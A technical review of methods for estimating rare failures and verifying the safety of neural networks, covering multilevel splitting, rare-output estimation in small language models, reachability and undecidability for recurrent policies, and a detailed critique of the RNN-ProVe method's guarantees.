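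The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where it agreed with plain sampling wherever sampling could find violations. But the random walks need more steps as the number of inputs grows, and Webb and colleagues had to lengthen them to keep the same accuracy on images with four times as many inputs.

If a network has no unsafe inputs, the levels keep approaching the limit without ever reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero does not prove safety, although the minimum can be extremely small (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment). A positive estimate always comes with actual violations that anyone can check. Webb and colleagues also warn against relying on the method when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the adversary needs only one violation, however rare.

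Multilevel splitting has no error bound that holds for every network after a fixed number of steps, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives one for plain sampling. The estimate is unbiased if the random walks sample perfectly from each level, but real walks can get stuck in one part of an unsafe set that has several. The score can also draw the copies to the wrong place. This happens when the output rises steadily towards a region that stays just below the safety limit, while the violations form a narrow spike elsewhere. Any fast method of this kind must fail on some networks, because reliably bounding the relative error would solve an NP-hard problem.

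### Rare outputs of language models

Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so a random walk cannot move through it in small continuous steps. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random token sequences from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

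Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change. In the toy example with the limit of 0.999, one could draw states only from the two squares of side 0.001 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half of these states are unsafe. The squares fill two millionths of the domain, so the estimate is half of that, one in a million. But if the new distribution covers only one of the corners, the estimate is half the true value, and one cannot detect the error from the samples alone.

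Wu and Hilton used two methods that rely on the model's gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One changes the token probabilities at each position separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole sequences. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output. The best version records the model's activation vector just before the output layer for each sampled input. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial vectors, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated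 parts can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation overall, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever an input that produces the output in question is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how common that hash is by treating the outputs as random.

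Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its raw estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that those probabilities are unknown in real applications. On the same models, they found that the unadjusted importance-sampling estimates often collapse to zero for the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method avoids this but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

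Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal vectors, which are continuous, unlike text. They fit a probability distribution to recorded vectors and move through successive levels towards vectors that give the target token the highest score. Their estimates are closer to the truth on average than those from extrapolation, but vary more from token to token. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, extrapolation is better because it tends to overestimate.

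Their method samples from the fitted distribution, so its estimates are only as accurate as the fit in the far tails, where there is little data to check it. They traced some severe underestimates to this problem. The event they measure is also much simpler than most real failures, since it concerns a single token from a small model that always outputs the most likely one.

Some recent work covers more realistic events. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They change the model's internal activations to make unsafe answers more likely, then reweight the results to estimate the rate for the unmodified model. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict from a small test set how often failures will occur once a model handles far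 more queries. Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling and approximate how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the layers. Their method can outperform sampling even on rare events, but its guarantees apply to wide networks with random weights, not to trained ones.

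## Which hidden states a recurrent policy can reach

The feasible hidden states of a recurrent policy are those that some real history can produce, so they depend on the trained weights, the environment and the policy's own behaviour. For instance, an agent that never enters a corridor has no memory of what is in it. An engineer doesn't choose these states the way they would choose the domain to verify for a feedforward policy, such as a small box of sensor readings.

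*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measured how much the hidden state reveals about the belief, the probability of each state of the environment given the history. As training progressed in the experiments, hidden states gained information about the belief and lost information about variables irrelevant to the task. If an agent can hold only a few different beliefs, the hidden states it can reach may therefore form small clusters in a large, mostly empty box.

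### A false alarm from a box

Suppose an observation x between 0 and 1 produces the hidden state (x, 1 − x). The feasible set is then the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If a hidden state is unsafe when its entries add up to more than 1.5, the policy is safe, because the entries always add up to 1.

A verifier that uses interval bounds records only the range of each entry of the hidden state. Both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the verifier checks the whole square and reports (1, 1) as a violation. The unsafe part of the square is a triangle with an area of 1/8, so uniform sampling would give a violation rate of 12.5 per cent, although the true rate is zero.

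Splitting the observation's range in half removes the alarm. For x up to 1/2, the entries are at most 1/2 and 1, and for larger x they are at most 1 and 1/2, so the sum is at most 1.5 in both halves. With k equal pieces, the bound on the sum is 1 + 1/k, so a safety limit of 1.01 would need 100 pieces. Policies with more observations need many more, because the number of pieces multiplies across observations and time steps.

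### Reaching a state within T steps

Deciding whether a policy can reach an unsafe hidden state within T steps is NP-hard even for T = 1. If the hidden state starts at zero and the first observation can be any point in a box, the new hidden state is one layer of ReLUs applied to that observation. A weighted sum of its entries can then be the output of any ReLU network with one hidden layer. The reachability question therefore includes the feedforward decision question for such networks as a special case, and that question is NP-complete.

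The problem remains hard even if the policy receives only one binary observation per step. The policy can read a truth assignment one variable at a time, using one part of its hidden state as a clock and another to count the true literals in each clause. For the earlier formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3), the observations 0, 0, 1 give counts of 1 and 3, while 1, 1, 0 gives 2 and 0. If the environment can produce either bit at every step, the policy can reach a state where every count is at least 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

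If each observation is either 0 or 1, there are 2ᵀ possible observation sequences over T steps, about a million for 20 steps and 10³⁰ for 100. The number of reachable hidden states can be much smaller, because different histories may lead to the same state. For example, a policy that only counts the ones it has seen has T + 1 possible states after T steps. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic and there is only one starting state, only one history is possible, and running the policy for T steps finds every hidden state it can reach in that time.

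The hardness proof by Marzari and Marchesini treats every hidden state in the domain as allowed, so it does not quite support the claim by Marzari and colleagues that the problem would remain intractable even with a perfect test of feasibility. A small change to the proof is enough to support that claim. In the modified version, the policy's first step copies an observation from the corners of a cube into its hidden state, and its second step compares a weighted sum of those entries with a threshold. Every corner is then feasible, so the test does not help, and counting the unsafe corners is the #P-complete problem for a single linear unit.

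### Unlimited time

Without a limit on the number of steps, the question of which hidden states a recurrent policy can reach becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm, however long it runs, can answer it correctly for every policy. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for a ReLU network that controls a physical system, called the plant. In their proof, the plant takes the network's output as its next state, so the network repeatedly processes its own output, as a recurrent policy does.

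The proof translates two-counter machines into networks. A two-counter machine is a program whose only memory is two whole-number counters and the current line number. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Simple as these programs are, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever stop. Here is one:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
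- Line 1: if the second counter is zero, go to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

The network's state holds the line number and the two counters, so it runs through (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. To carry out the right instruction, the network needs to know whether the line number p equals ℓ. For whole numbers,

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. Each instruction has its own part of the network, which changes the state only when this test gives 1. The network reaches the line "stop" exactly when the program stops.

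Three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a wider version with one hidden layer, which takes seven iterations to carry out each instruction. Merging its linear output layer with the weights of the next step gives the simplest kind of ReLU recurrent policy, one that receives the same observation at every step.

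The idea is much older. As Schilling and Zimmermann recount, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that recurrent networks can carry out unbounded computations like those of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The networks' units use a ReLU capped at 1. In 1996, Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded two-counter machines in recurrent networks with ordinary ReLUs.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic and an unlimited horizon. In the counter construction, entries of the hidden state can grow without limit. If values are confined between 0 and 1, unlimited memory has to be stored in the digits of a number, which requires unlimited precision. A real hidden state with 64 entries of 32 bits has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, about 10⁶¹⁶. If the observation never changes, the policy must eventually repeat a state, so which states it reaches is decidable in principle, but simulating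 it until it repeats could take about 10⁶¹⁶ steps, which is far too many. Undecidability also does not apply to the many tasks that end after a fixed number of steps.

The hard part is proving that a policy is safe forever. If an unsafe state is reachable, a search that checks one step, then two, then three will eventually find it, provided it can compute the reachable sets exactly. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a class of plants that includes those switching between finitely many linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control. If no unsafe state is reachable, the search may never finish. A short proof of safety may still exist for an individual policy. In the example above, the second counter is always zero, so line 1 always jumps back and the program never stops.

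### Unrolling

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) turns a recurrent policy into a feedforward one by choosing a sequence length and copying the recurrent layer once for each time step. The copies receive successive observations, and each passes its hidden state to the next. The two networks compute the same function on sequences of the chosen length.

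The method also needs the environment to be described by piecewise linear rules that link actions to later observations. Akintunde and colleagues approximated the motion of a pendulum with a ReLU network, then passed the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which consist of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The method is sound and complete for this model up to the chosen number of steps. It considers only hidden states that the modelled environment can produce, so the (x, 1 − x) example would cause no false alarm.

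The tests used a policy with 16 hidden units and covered up to eight steps. In one counterexample, the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the policy pushed it in the same direction three times. The running time depended heavily on the encoding. The first version multiplied all observations by the input weights at the start and carried the results forward. The second carried the raw observations until it needed them, which meant carrying less, because the pendulum has only two observed values and the policy has 16 hidden units. On one eight-step question, the second version took 0.7 seconds, compared with 693 seconds for the first.

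The encoding adds a new unrolling for each action, so eight actions need unrollings of lengths 1 to 8, which makes 36 copies of the recurrent layer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced a more direct encoding. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) added quickly computed bounds that determine whether some ReLUs are active or inactive before the solver starts. It compared the three methods on a moon-landing policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units, checking whether the lander's tilt stays below π/20 at a given step.

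| Step | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 s | 6.7 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 437 s | 27.1 s | 14.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972 s | 80.4 s | 49.6 s |
| 7 | over 10,000 s | 160 s | 99.2 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 2,241 s | 553 s |

The latest gain is a factor of four at step 10, although Hosseini and colleagues describe it as around an order of magnitude at larger time steps. Their method still takes 11 times as long for ten steps as for five, and a landing can take hundreds of steps. In a task with several agents, they found that the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

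### Bounds that move forward in time

Bound propagation avoids the solver by computing a set that contains all reachable hidden states after one step, then using that set to bound the next step. It is fast, but errors can build up. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one memory entry z, which starts at 0:

z_t = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + z_{t−1}).

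The first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs as independent, with ranges from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2. Under these bounds the first could exceed the second by as much as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. After three steps the bound is 3, and the verifier cannot prove that z is at most 2.

Better descriptions of the set can preserve the relationships between entries. POPQORN, a 2019 method by Ching-Yun Ko and colleagues, bounds recurrent networks with linear functions. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues (2023) use star sets. A star set contains every point reached by adding multiples of chosen directions to a centre, where the multiples satisfy linear constraints. It can represent the line in the first example exactly, as (0, 1) + x(1, −1) with x between 0 and 1, so it causes no false alarm there. If a ReLU is on for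 some states in the set and off for others, the method must still split the set or enlarge it.

Marzari and Marchesini point out that such methods mainly address robustness. They start from a known sequence of inputs and let each input vary within a small range. Even if the bounds on the network are exact, this can admit histories that the environment cannot produce. Suppose a robot moves at most one cell per step and observes its position. If each position can vary separately by two cells, the set of histories includes jumps the robot cannot make. These methods also depend on the starting sequence, whereas the set of feasible hidden states covers every history that can occur.

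### Invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step. If no unsafe state satisfies it, the policy is safe at all times, and proving this requires examining only one step. "The second counter is zero" is such a condition for the two-counter program.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use invariants to avoid making copies of the network. They replace each memory entry with an ordinary input and add one more input for the time t. The invariant limits each memory entry to a range that can depend on t. In their example, a single unit computes h_t = ReLU(x_t + h_{t−1}), where x_t lies between −3 and 3 and the memory starts at 0. They ask whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. At step t, the stored value is at most 3(t − 1). Adding an input of at most 3 gives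 at most 3t, which is the bound on the stored value at step t + 1, so the bound is an invariant. The output is therefore at most 15 within five steps and cannot reach 16.

A feedforward verifier checks both the invariant and the safety property. The network it checks hardly grows with the number of steps the property covers, whereas unrolling multiplies the network's size by that number. Jacoby and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks. The method covers plain ReLU recurrent networks, and they leave gated ones to future work.

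The hard part is finding a strong enough invariant. Jacoby and colleagues try candidates of a fixed form and refine them when a check fails. But separate ranges for the memory entries cannot express h1 + h2 = 1, so in the (x, 1 − x) example they would allow (1, 1). An invariant that relates the entries would prove safety immediately.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants by computing sets of states. They start with the initial states and add everything the system can reach in one more step, until nothing new appears. They also start with all states and apply the step repeatedly until only safe ones remain. In the (x, 1 − x) example, one exact step takes every hidden state to the line, which is enough to prove safety from then on.

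The search was tested on policies that balance a pole on a cart, using a piecewise linear approximation of the motion. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, it proved in under 12 seconds that the pole's angle always stays below each of four limits. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser ones, although the strictest limit implies both. A failed search can therefore be weak evidence about whether a policy is safe. The proofs are about the approximate environment, and apply to the real one only if the approximation includes everything the real one can do.

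### Finite-state controllers

Steven Carr and colleagues (2021) extract a finite-state machine from the trained policy. This generally means grouping hidden states into a limited number of memory nodes, then recording the action and next node for each node and observation. If the environment also has finitely many states, a program can visit every reachable pair of environment state and memory node. With 256 grid cells and 100 nodes, there are at most 25,600 pairs, and checking them covers runs of any length.

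The resulting proof is about the machine, and it applies to the original policy only if both choose the same actions on every history that can occur. Otherwise the designer has to deploy the machine instead. A coarse grouping can merge two hidden states that lead to different actions, while a fine one may need too many nodes. Dividing each entry of a 64-entry hidden state into three ranges gives 3⁶⁴ cells, about 3 × 10³⁰. Feasible states may occupy very few of these cells, but it is difficult to find all the occupied cells. Marzari and Marchesini report that such discretisations scale exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which restricts them to small recurrent networks. They instead train a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states, which does not prove that the set is complete.

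### Policies that attend to their whole history

A Transformer policy uses attention over the entries for past steps instead of a hidden state of fixed size. At each step, attention computes new weights and takes a weighted average of those entries. Marzari and colleagues list verifying such policies as an open problem. The only Transformer entry in their overview of tools covers robustness but not safety, and they rate it as not ready for reinforcement learning.

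Bounding the attention weights raises the same problem as the first example. With two past steps, the weights are w and 1 − w. If both steps contribute the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but bounding each weight separately between 0 and 1 allows a total of 2. With T past steps, it allows a total of T. A verifier therefore has to keep the constraint that the weights sum to 1, and also bound the exponential functions that produce them.

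The domain is also harder to describe. If the policy takes only the last 100 steps as input and each step has five numbers, the verifier can treat the policy as a feedforward network with 500 inputs, but it must still determine which 100-step sequences can occur. If the policy takes its whole history as input, the number of inputs grows at every step, so an invariant has to describe sequences of every length. Grouping internal vectors into memory nodes is also unreliable, because two histories that produce the same vector now may lead to different actions later, when the policy uses the original observations again.

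## Measuring unsafe hidden states: RNN-ProVe

Marzari and Marchesini call the problem of measuring a recurrent policy's unsafe hidden states #RNN-Verification. Given a trained policy, the current observation, a domain of hidden states and a description of the unsafe actions, the problem is to compute the volume of the feasible hidden states from which the policy acts unsafely on that observation. In a May 2026 paper, they prove that computing this volume is #P-hard and present RNN-ProVe, a method for estimating it.

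### The hardness proof

The proof starts from Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. Marzari and Marchesini describe the result as a network on the cube whose output is positive exactly at the satisfying assignments. They cite a 2023 theorem by Marzari and colleagues for the claim that measuring the volume of the inputs with positive output is equivalent to counting those assignments. Finally, they fix the observation for a single step, which turns the recurrent policy into a feedforward network with the hidden state as its input.

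The last step is correct, but the first two are not. A ReLU network is continuous, so if its output is positive at a corner, it is also positive at every point close enough to that corner. It therefore cannot be positive only at the satisfying corners. The 2023 theorem doesn't close the gap, because it is about counting grid points, not computing volume. The result still holds, because one step of the simplest recurrent policy can produce a cube with one flat cut, whose volume is #P-hard to compute.

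The proof also assumes that a single step of the policy can compute whatever network the formula requires. The policies in the experiments use a GRU, which is not a ReLU layer, but a different argument covers them. A GRU computes

h_t = z h_{t−1} + (1 − z) c,

where the gate z is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and the candidate c is a tanh, which is zero at zero. If all the GRU's weights and biases are zero, then z = 1/2 and c = 0, so the new hidden state is exactly half the old one. A linear output layer can compare a weighted sum of its entries with a threshold, which again gives a box with one flat cut. Measuring the unsafe part of a box of hidden states is therefore #P-hard for GRU policies too, even if they contain no ReLU.

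This GRU also shows how much the proof depends on replacing the feasible set with the whole box. If the hidden state starts at zero, as it usually does, it stays at zero. The policy then has only one feasible hidden state, which a program can check by running the network once. For the problem to be hard on feasible states, the policy must be able to fill its memory with many different values, as in the modified proof from the previous section.

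Smooth functions like those in a GRU raise a further problem for exact methods. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm can answer the decision question for all feedforward networks with S-shaped functions and ReLUs if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists is Tarski's exponential function problem, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists as unsolved. A GRU step can be described by such statements, so the second algorithm would cover GRUs as well. In practice, this matters only when the largest output exactly equals the safety limit, because sufficiently tight numerical bounds settle every other case.

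### How the method works

During training, RNN-ProVe records pairs of an environment state s, such as the agent's position, and the policy's hidden state h on arrival there. The training rewards varied behaviour so that the agent reaches the same position by many routes. RNN-ProVe then trains a classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units to predict whether h is feasible in s.

To verify the policy in a state s, RNN-ProVe draws hidden states uniformly at random from the box of possible values and discards those that the classifier rejects. It then runs the policy on each remaining hidden state, together with the observation for s. The estimated violation rate is the fraction of these hidden states for which the policy chooses an unsafe action.

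In the toy policy with output |h1 − h2|, for example, real histories might produce exactly the states in which h1 and h2 differ by at most 0.6. These states fill 84 per cent of the square, and the unsafe ones, where the difference is more than 0.5, fill 9 per cent of it. A perfect classifier would keep about 8,400 of 10,000 random states, and about 900 of those would be unsafe. The estimated unsafe share would be 10.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the whole square.

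### The stated guarantee

Marzari and Marchesini state that the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate on held-out pairs, an allowance for the uncertainty of that measurement, and an allowance for the random choice of hidden states. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for each allowance.

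In their example, the margin is five percentage points and the confidence 99.9 per cent. The classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the held-out pairs, which leaves two points for each allowance, and each may fail with probability 0.0005. This requires

ln(4000) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,370

held-out pairs and the same number of hidden states. (The paper prints ln(2000), which would give about 9,500, but its stated total of 10,362 is nearly right.) The 10,370 hidden states have to be ones that the classifier keeps. If it keeps about one in eight, as in the smallest experiment, RNN-ProVe must draw about 81,000.

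### Results on grids and box pushing

In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a grid from the top left to the bottom right. About a fifth of the cells are obstacles, and an action is unsafe if it leads to a collision. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per task and averaged the results. As a baseline, they measured the unsafe volume with an adapted version of POPQORN, the earlier method that encloses a recurrent network between linear functions. They also sampled the whole box without checking feasibility.

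| Task | Hidden entries | Method | Violation rate | Stated margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | Linear bounds, exact feasibility test | 1.44% | none | 223 s |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | Linear bounds, classifier | 1.43% | none | 216 s |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | Sampling the whole box | 23.87% | none | 0.02 s |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | RNN-ProVe | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 0.03 s |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | Linear bounds, classifier | 13.01% | none | 1,051 s |
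| 8×8 grid | 8 | Sampling the whole box | 21.24% | none | 0.02 s |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | RNN-ProVe | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 0.02 s |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | Linear bounds, classifier | none | none | over 45 min |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | Sampling the whole box | 4.94% | none | 0.02 s |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | RNN-ProVe | 0.79% | 2.61 points | 0.02 s |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | RNN-ProVe | 1.18% | 1.76 points | 0.02 s |
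| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | RNN-ProVe | 1.73% | 2.12 points | 0.05 s |

(The sampling rows use a million draws, and the margins are for 99 per cent confidence.)

On the smallest grid, ignoring feasibility makes the violation rate about 17 times too high. The classifier gives nearly the same result as the exact feasibility test, which is the best evidence that the approach works. RNN-ProVe's running times must exclude training the classifier, since they are almost the same as for sampling without one. That is reasonable if the developer wants to check many states, because the same classifier can be used for all of them. Marzari and Marchesini also mapped the violation rate in each cell of the 8×8 grid. Policies that had scored well in training failed much more often in some cells near obstacles than elsewhere, which an average score would not reveal.

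The larger grids provide weaker evidence. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their agreement tests the sampling but not whether the classifier correctly identifies feasible states. On the 16×16 grid, the baseline ran out of time. Marzari and Marchesini describe the violation rate there as below 1 per cent, but with a margin of 2.61 points, the true rate could be as high as 3.4 per cent even if the guarantee holds.

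In the box-pushing task, two agents have to push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. Both should push when they stand in front of the box. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues say that such a team violates this requirement if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads to the wrong action. This definition lets us check each agent separately, but the separate results don't determine how often the team fails. If each agent fails in 1 per cent of cases, the team fails in 1 to 2 per cent, depending on how often both fail at once. Some pairs of hidden states may also never occur together, even though each is feasible for its own agent.

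The sample counts for box pushing are also puzzling. Drawing ten times as many hidden states should leave about ten times as many after filtering, as it does in the navigation tasks. In box pushing, the number left only doubled, from 20,320 to 41,061 on the smaller grid and from 32,413 to 65,027 on the larger one. This is practically impossible with independent draws and a fixed classifier, so either the reported sample sizes or the description of the sampling is probably wrong for this task.

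### Dividing by the box or by the feasible set

The theorem and the algorithm use different denominators. The theorem divides the volume of the unsafe feasible states by the volume of the whole box, while the algorithm divides the number of unsafe states it finds by the number of states it keeps. In the toy example, the two ratios are 9 per cent and 10.7 per cent, respectively.

The gap is much larger in the experiments. On the 4×4 grid, RNN-ProVe kept 12.7 per cent of its samples and found that 1.42 per cent of those were unsafe. The theorem's rate, which is the share of the box that is both feasible and unsafe, is therefore about 0.18 per cent. The estimate of 1.42 per cent differs from it by 1.24 points, and the stated margin is 1.0. On the 8×8 grid, the theorem's rate would be about 1.5 per cent and the estimate is 13.37 per cent, with a stated margin of about one point. Both estimates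 miss the theorem's rate by more than the stated margin, so the theorem as written is false.

The obvious fix is to define the violation rate as the unsafe share of the feasible set, which is what a developer wants to know, but this makes the estimate more sensitive to the classifier's errors. If the classifier mislabels a share e of the box and the feasible set fills a share q of it, the estimate can be wrong by about e/q. With q at 12.7 per cent, that is about eight times e.

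On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64 per cent of the held-out pairs. Of the million samples from the box, RNN-ProVe kept 127,015 and found about 1,000 of them unsafe. If the classifier had the same error rate on the box, it misclassified 16,400 samples. In the worst case, these were all feasible unsafe states that it wrongly rejected, and the true unsafe rate would be 17,400 out of 143,400, or about 12 per cent. Nothing suggests that the errors are all of this kind, but a guarantee has to allow for that possibility.

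### Testing the classifier on the right states

This calculation also assumes that the held-out error rate applies to hidden states drawn uniformly from the box, as the guarantee requires. A held-out fifth of the recorded data can't be used to check this, because running a policy produces only feasible hidden states. If the feasible region filled only 1 per cent of the box, a classifier could accept 12.7 per cent of the box, including that whole region. It would make no mistakes on recorded states, yet more than nine tenths of the samples it kept would be infeasible.

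Adding random points labelled "infeasible" to the held-out data would reveal this classifier's flaw, but some of those points might be feasible states that the agent never visited. Labelling them correctly requires the feasibility test that the classifier is supposed to replace. Marzari and Marchesini had such a test only for the 4×4 grid, where it confirmed the result.

Held-out pairs come from the same training runs as the training data, so both miss the same hidden states. If the agent never took a certain route, the hidden states that route would produce do not affect the measured error rate. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories. They say that the guarantee accounts for this dependence, but the error formula has no term for it.

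A small error of this kind can have a large effect, because the classifier rejects most of the unsafe volume. On the 4×4 grid, RNN-ProVe discards more than 99 per cent of the unsafe states in the box. If one in a hundred rejected states were really feasible, and unsafe as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 3.1 per cent instead of 1.42 per cent.

The training data may also contain hidden states that the finished policy cannot produce, because the weights change during training and the same history then gives a different hidden state. A developer can avoid this by replaying the recorded observations and actions through the finished network and storing the new hidden states.

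Another problem is the size of the held-out set. For the navigation tasks, the stated margins equal the classifier's measured error plus twice the sampling allowance for the hidden states kept. This is correct only if the held-out set has as many pairs as RNN-ProVe keeps hidden states. On the 4×4 grid, RNN-ProVe keeps 12,637 hidden states from 100,000 draws and 127,359 from a million, but drawing more hidden states does not add held-out pairs. If the held-out set had 12,637 pairs, the margin for a million draws would be about 2.1 points, not 1.0. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent pairs, while hidden states from the same episode tend to be similar.

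The sampling establishes the share of unsafe states among those the classifier accepts. With 127,359 accepted states and a rate of 1.42 per cent, the random error in this share is only about 0.1 percentage points. More samples would add almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining doubt is about the classifier.

### The volume of finitely many histories

In these tasks, the feasible hidden states have zero volume. Each finite history in a grid world produces a single hidden state. An agent with four possible moves has at most 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) sequences of 20 moves, and a finite set of points has zero volume. A test that accepted only the exact feasible states would therefore reject almost every random sample. RNN-ProVe keeps about an eighth of the samples, so its classifier must accept whole regions around the recorded states. The "exact" feasibility test must also accept more than the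 exact feasible states, or any volume measured with it would be zero.

Longer histories do not change this. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer study networks with small weights, in which every step brings any two hidden states closer together. They prove that if the inputs come from a finite alphabet, the hidden states gather on a fractal, and they bound its dimension. If k inputs can follow one another in any order and each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most r < 1, the dimension is at most log k / log(1/r).

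A policy with one memory entry and inputs x of 0 or 1 gives a simple example:

h_t = h_{t−1}/3 + 2x_t/3.

Starting from a state between 0 and 1, the first input puts the hidden state in either the lowest or the highest third of the interval, and each further step reduces the total length of the possible intervals to two thirds of what it was. After 20 steps, the possible states lie in about a million intervals that together cover 0.03 per cent of the range. In the limit they form the Cantor set, which has dimension log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, and zero length. For a policy with 12 memory entries and 16 possible observations, a step that halves all distances would give a dimension of at most 4. Trained policies need not have small weights, so this bound may not apply to them, but the states that finite histories can produce still have zero volume.

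A ratio of two vanishing volumes can still be meaningful. If hidden states above 1/2 are unsafe in the Cantor example and we divide the range into 3, 9 or 27 equal cells, half of the cells that contain feasible states are unsafe in each case. A developer could define the violation rate of a real policy in the same way and check whether it converges as the cells get smaller.

Other definitions of the violation rate give different values. Suppose three histories bring an agent to the same position. Two of them produce almost the same hidden state, from which the policy acts safely. The third produces a quite different hidden state and leads to a collision, but it accounts for only one visit in a thousand. The violation rate is one third if every history counts equally, about one half if every small region of hidden states counts equally, and 0.1 per cent if each history is weighted by how often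 it occurs. RNN-ProVe's uniform sampling is closest to counting regions equally. Marzari and Marchesini, however, describe their percentages as the share of feasible histories that lead to a violation, which counts histories equally.

### Running the policy instead

A simpler method is to run the finished policy many times and record what it does in the state of interest. Every hidden state that occurs in these runs is feasible, so the method needs no classifier. About 10,370 independent visits would estimate the violation rate to within two percentage points with 99.95 per cent confidence. Each violation would come with a history that anyone can replay, whereas one that RNN-ProVe finds may not correspond to any real history. The recorded pairs become a sample of this kind once the developer recomputes them with the final weights. The paper compares RNN-ProVe with uniform sampling from the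 box but not with this method.

The argument for a classifier is that it can generalise to feasible hidden states that never came up in the recorded runs. Running the policy also takes a long time if it rarely visits the state being tested, and the result depends on how the histories are generated. If nothing in the task or the policy is random, there is only one history to test. To get others, the developer has to add random moves or sensor noise, and the violation rate will depend on how much they add. RNN-ProVe's results depend on a similar choice, because its training data come from whatever exploration took place during training.

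### Limits and later work

RNN-ProVe is designed for tasks with discrete states, actions and observations. Marzari and Marchesini suggest dividing continuous spaces into cells or using outer bounds on the reachable hidden states, but leave both to future work. They also recommend checking every history instead of sampling when there are fewer histories than the number of samples needed.

Plain sampling requires too many samples to measure very rare violations, a problem that multilevel splitting can often avoid. The RNN-ProVe paper warns of this problem but attributes it to the complexity of the counting problem rather than to its method. Even with multilevel splitting, the classifier's errors would still affect RNN-ProVe's estimates, and these errors matter most when the true rate is low.

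No reply to the paper or independent test of the method seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The later survey by Marzari and colleagues, who include both of the paper's authors, does not mention RNN-ProVe. It lists recurrent policies as an open challenge, including the question of how to describe feasible histories without listing them all or using bounds that are too loose. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) addresses the related problem of robustness.
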